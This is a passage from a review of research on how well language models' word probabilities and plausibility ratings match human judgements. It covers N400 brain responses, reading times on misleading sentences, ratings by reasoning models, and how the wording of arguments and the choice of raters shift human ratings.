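Kauf and colleagues also suspect, more speculatively, that a model would need a different training objective to acquire stable knowledge of events, because predicting words encourages it to organize meanings by similarity and association. They point out that language and knowledge of the world can be separate in people, and cite a study that showed this for event plausibility. Their own data are some evidence against the need for a different objective, since larger models did better with the same one.

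### Quick prediction and considered judgement

A left-to-right model assigns a probability to each word before processing the rest of the sentence, whereas a rater reads the whole sentence and thinks about it before choosing a number. Measures taken while people read may therefore be a fairer match for a model's probabilities than ratings are.

#### Brain responses

*Strong Prediction* compared the two kinds of human measure directly. Fifty people read 125 sentence beginnings with different endings while electrodes recorded the N400, the brain's response to unexpected words. The table gives one example of each kind of ending, with averages for all 125 sentence beginnings. Other students had supplied the cloze probabilities and the plausibility ratings, which ran from 1 (very plausible) to 5 (very implausible).

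| "It's hard to admit when one is …" | Cloze probability | Plausibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| wrong (the most expected ending) | 49.8% | 1.4 |
| incorrect (related to the expected ending) | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| lonely (unrelated to it) | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| screened (implausible) | 0% | 4.3 |

People rated endings like "incorrect" and "lonely" as equally plausible, and hardly anyone completed the sentences with either. But the N400, an early brain response, was smaller for words like "incorrect" than for words like "lonely", and almost the same as for words like "wrong". The N400 was therefore sensitive to semantic relatedness when the ratings weren't, much as the models' probabilities were when a related word made an impossible sentence more probable.

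GPT-3's surprisal predicted the size of the N400 better than any other single measure. The plausibility ratings came second, and adding them to surprisal did not significantly improve the prediction.

GPT-3's surprisal also correlated with the plausibility ratings at 0.85, much higher than for the animate-animate sentences of Kauf and colleagues. The materials probably explain much of the difference. A quarter of the endings were clearly implausible and the rest clearly plausible, so almost any measure that separated the two groups would correlate well. The researchers also scored only the final word, which removes the influence of the other words' frequencies.

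The early response differs from considered judgement even more clearly when roles are reversed. *Strong Prediction* reviews an experiment in which "For breakfast the eggs would only eat" did not produce a larger N400 than "For breakfast the boys would only eat". Anyone asked to rate the two sentences would notice the difference. The participants seem not to have registered at first which noun was doing the eating, a failure that resembles the models' weakness with reversed roles.

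Older neural networks assigned higher surprisal to reversed sentences such as "The hearty meal was devouring" than to the sensible versions, but the N400, an early brain response, was no larger for the reversed sentences. Surprisal from newer models might behave differently, but this was still an open question when the study appeared in 2024.

Plausibility also affects later parts of the brain's response. Quante and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 32 students as they read the German stories about pigs and birds. The N400 increased in steps from expected to unexpected to implausible endings. After the N400, only the implausible endings produced a positive voltage at the back of the head. There was also some evidence that the response at the front left of the head differed between impossible endings and those that were implausible but possible. Readers thus seem to work out whether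 an event makes sense partly after their first reaction, in a later response that a word's probability doesn't account for.

#### Reading times

Ceháková and Chromý found a similar division in how people read misleading sentences. Their participants revealed each sentence word by word and then answered a question about it. One Czech sentence reads at first as though Luděk had searched a shopkeeper, but turns out to be about searching the shopkeeper's van. The researchers tested how well cloze probability, surprisal, plausibility and the frequency of the structure predicted reading times and correct answers.

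| Measure | Reading time at or after the word that corrects the misreading | Accuracy of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze probability of the interpretations | Predicted it | Predicted it |
| Surprisal of that word | Predicted it | No significant effect |
| Plausibility of the correct reading | No significant effect | Predicted it |

Surprisal was related to how fast people read, and plausibility to whether they reached the right interpretation. This fits the view that surprisal captures quick prediction and plausibility captures considered judgement.

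The evidence is modest. Ceháková and Chromý tested three versions each of surprisal and plausibility, and only one of each had a significant effect on the garden-path sentences. They calculated surprisal with a Czech version of GPT-2 that has 124 million parameters, so a better model might have predicted more. Cloze probability did better, but this is less surprising than it sounds, because they counted how many people had interpreted the beginning of a sentence in each way, rather than how many supplied a particular next word. Those interpretations are close to what the reading task measured.

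#### Models that reason before they answer

If models disagree with people because they give a first reaction while people give a considered judgement, letting a model reason before it rates should reduce the disagreement. Baghel and colleagues found that more reasoning generally brought models closer to people. But Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, found that large differences can remain.

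Researchers split each of 105 items from an existing test of everyday reasoning into two pairs of statements, making 210 pairs. One item, for example, paired a drought in a region with the crops dying, and the same drought with the water becoming contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely the second statement was, given the first, on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each pair 30 times using the same guide to the scale.

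The models agreed with people about the very likely and the very unlikely pairs. They rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale, where people gave many, although GPT-5 gave more middle ratings than the other models did. New groups of people reproduced the original middle ratings. People's ratings also varied more than Gemini 3's for all 210 pairs.

The same weakness with intermediate cases appeared in the likely and unlikely events. But Kamath and colleagues had no version of each model without reasoning, so they can't tell whether or how reasoning affected it.

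Studies that switched reasoning on and off used tasks other than plausibility rating. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three models predicted individual people's survey answers. Reasoning raised the correlation with the real answers by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, but made no significant difference for Ministral 3. It also took between 3 and 21 times as long. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), reasoning made models much better at working out who did what in complicated sentences, whether or not the events were plausible. Claude improved more on the implausible sentences, while Gemini and DeepSeek improved more on the plausible ones.

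*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the effort people needed for the same problems. The correlation was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering. This difference was not significant, so reasoning may contribute little to the match with human effort.

The reading experiments suggest a test with people as well, who could rate the nanny sentences under strong time pressure. If hurried ratings were as far from the models' probabilities as unhurried ones, the difference between quick and considered responses would not explain the gap. The students who judged the unexpected bicycle sentences became less accurate when they had to hurry, but no one compared their answers with a model's.

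### The raters and their task

Human ratings can change with the question and the setting, although all these explanations treat them as the standard. *Arguments that Alter Minds* collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. Each answer came with an argument written by GPT-4o.

On the five-point scale, an argument against an answer lowered its average rating by 0.94 points in one set of questions and 0.76 in the other. For the answers that were supposed to be correct, the drop was more than a point. The arguments only drew attention to circumstances that might apply, such as some people sharing a bedroom, and added no new facts about the situation.

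Arguments in favour raised people's ratings of the wrong answers but lowered their ratings of the correct ones, by 0.26 and 0.44 points in the two sets. The paper's explanation, again based on Grice, is that people start to doubt an obvious answer when someone bothers to argue that it is plausible. The models' ratings of the correct answers went up instead. Whether people and models agree can therefore depend on what comes before the question, even when the answers stay the same.

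Smaller changes matter much less. Kamath and colleagues had a new group of 30 people rate 30 of their pairs, and a third group rate them with slightly different instructions. The rank correlations with the original averages were 0.98 and 0.97. The pairs covered a wide range of likelihood, which makes high correlations easier to reach, but the results are still good evidence that the averages don't depend on one group or on the exact wording of the instructions.

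All these raters were native speakers of English in Britain, the United States or Canada, recruited through the same website. The result is therefore weak evidence about people elsewhere. Other studies also relied on groups that were easy to recruit, such as students in Prague or crowd workers in the United States. A difference between a model and one such group might disappear with another group.

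Some disagreements are probably of this kind, especially where the human preference was weak. An ogre mesmerizing a pixie may well be as plausible as the reverse, in which case the models' answer is no worse than the label. Kamath and colleagues also found that people never closely agreed that something was moderately likely. Participants' ratings of such pairs spread widely around a single peak, so individual ratings vary a lot even when the average is in the middle of the scale.

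The task and the choice of raters are much less likely to explain the clear errors. People clearly preferred a craftsman teaching a trainee to a trainee teaching a craftsman, but most of the models did not. If raters from another country, answering a differently worded question, showed the same preference, the errors would come from the models or from the way researchers scored them.
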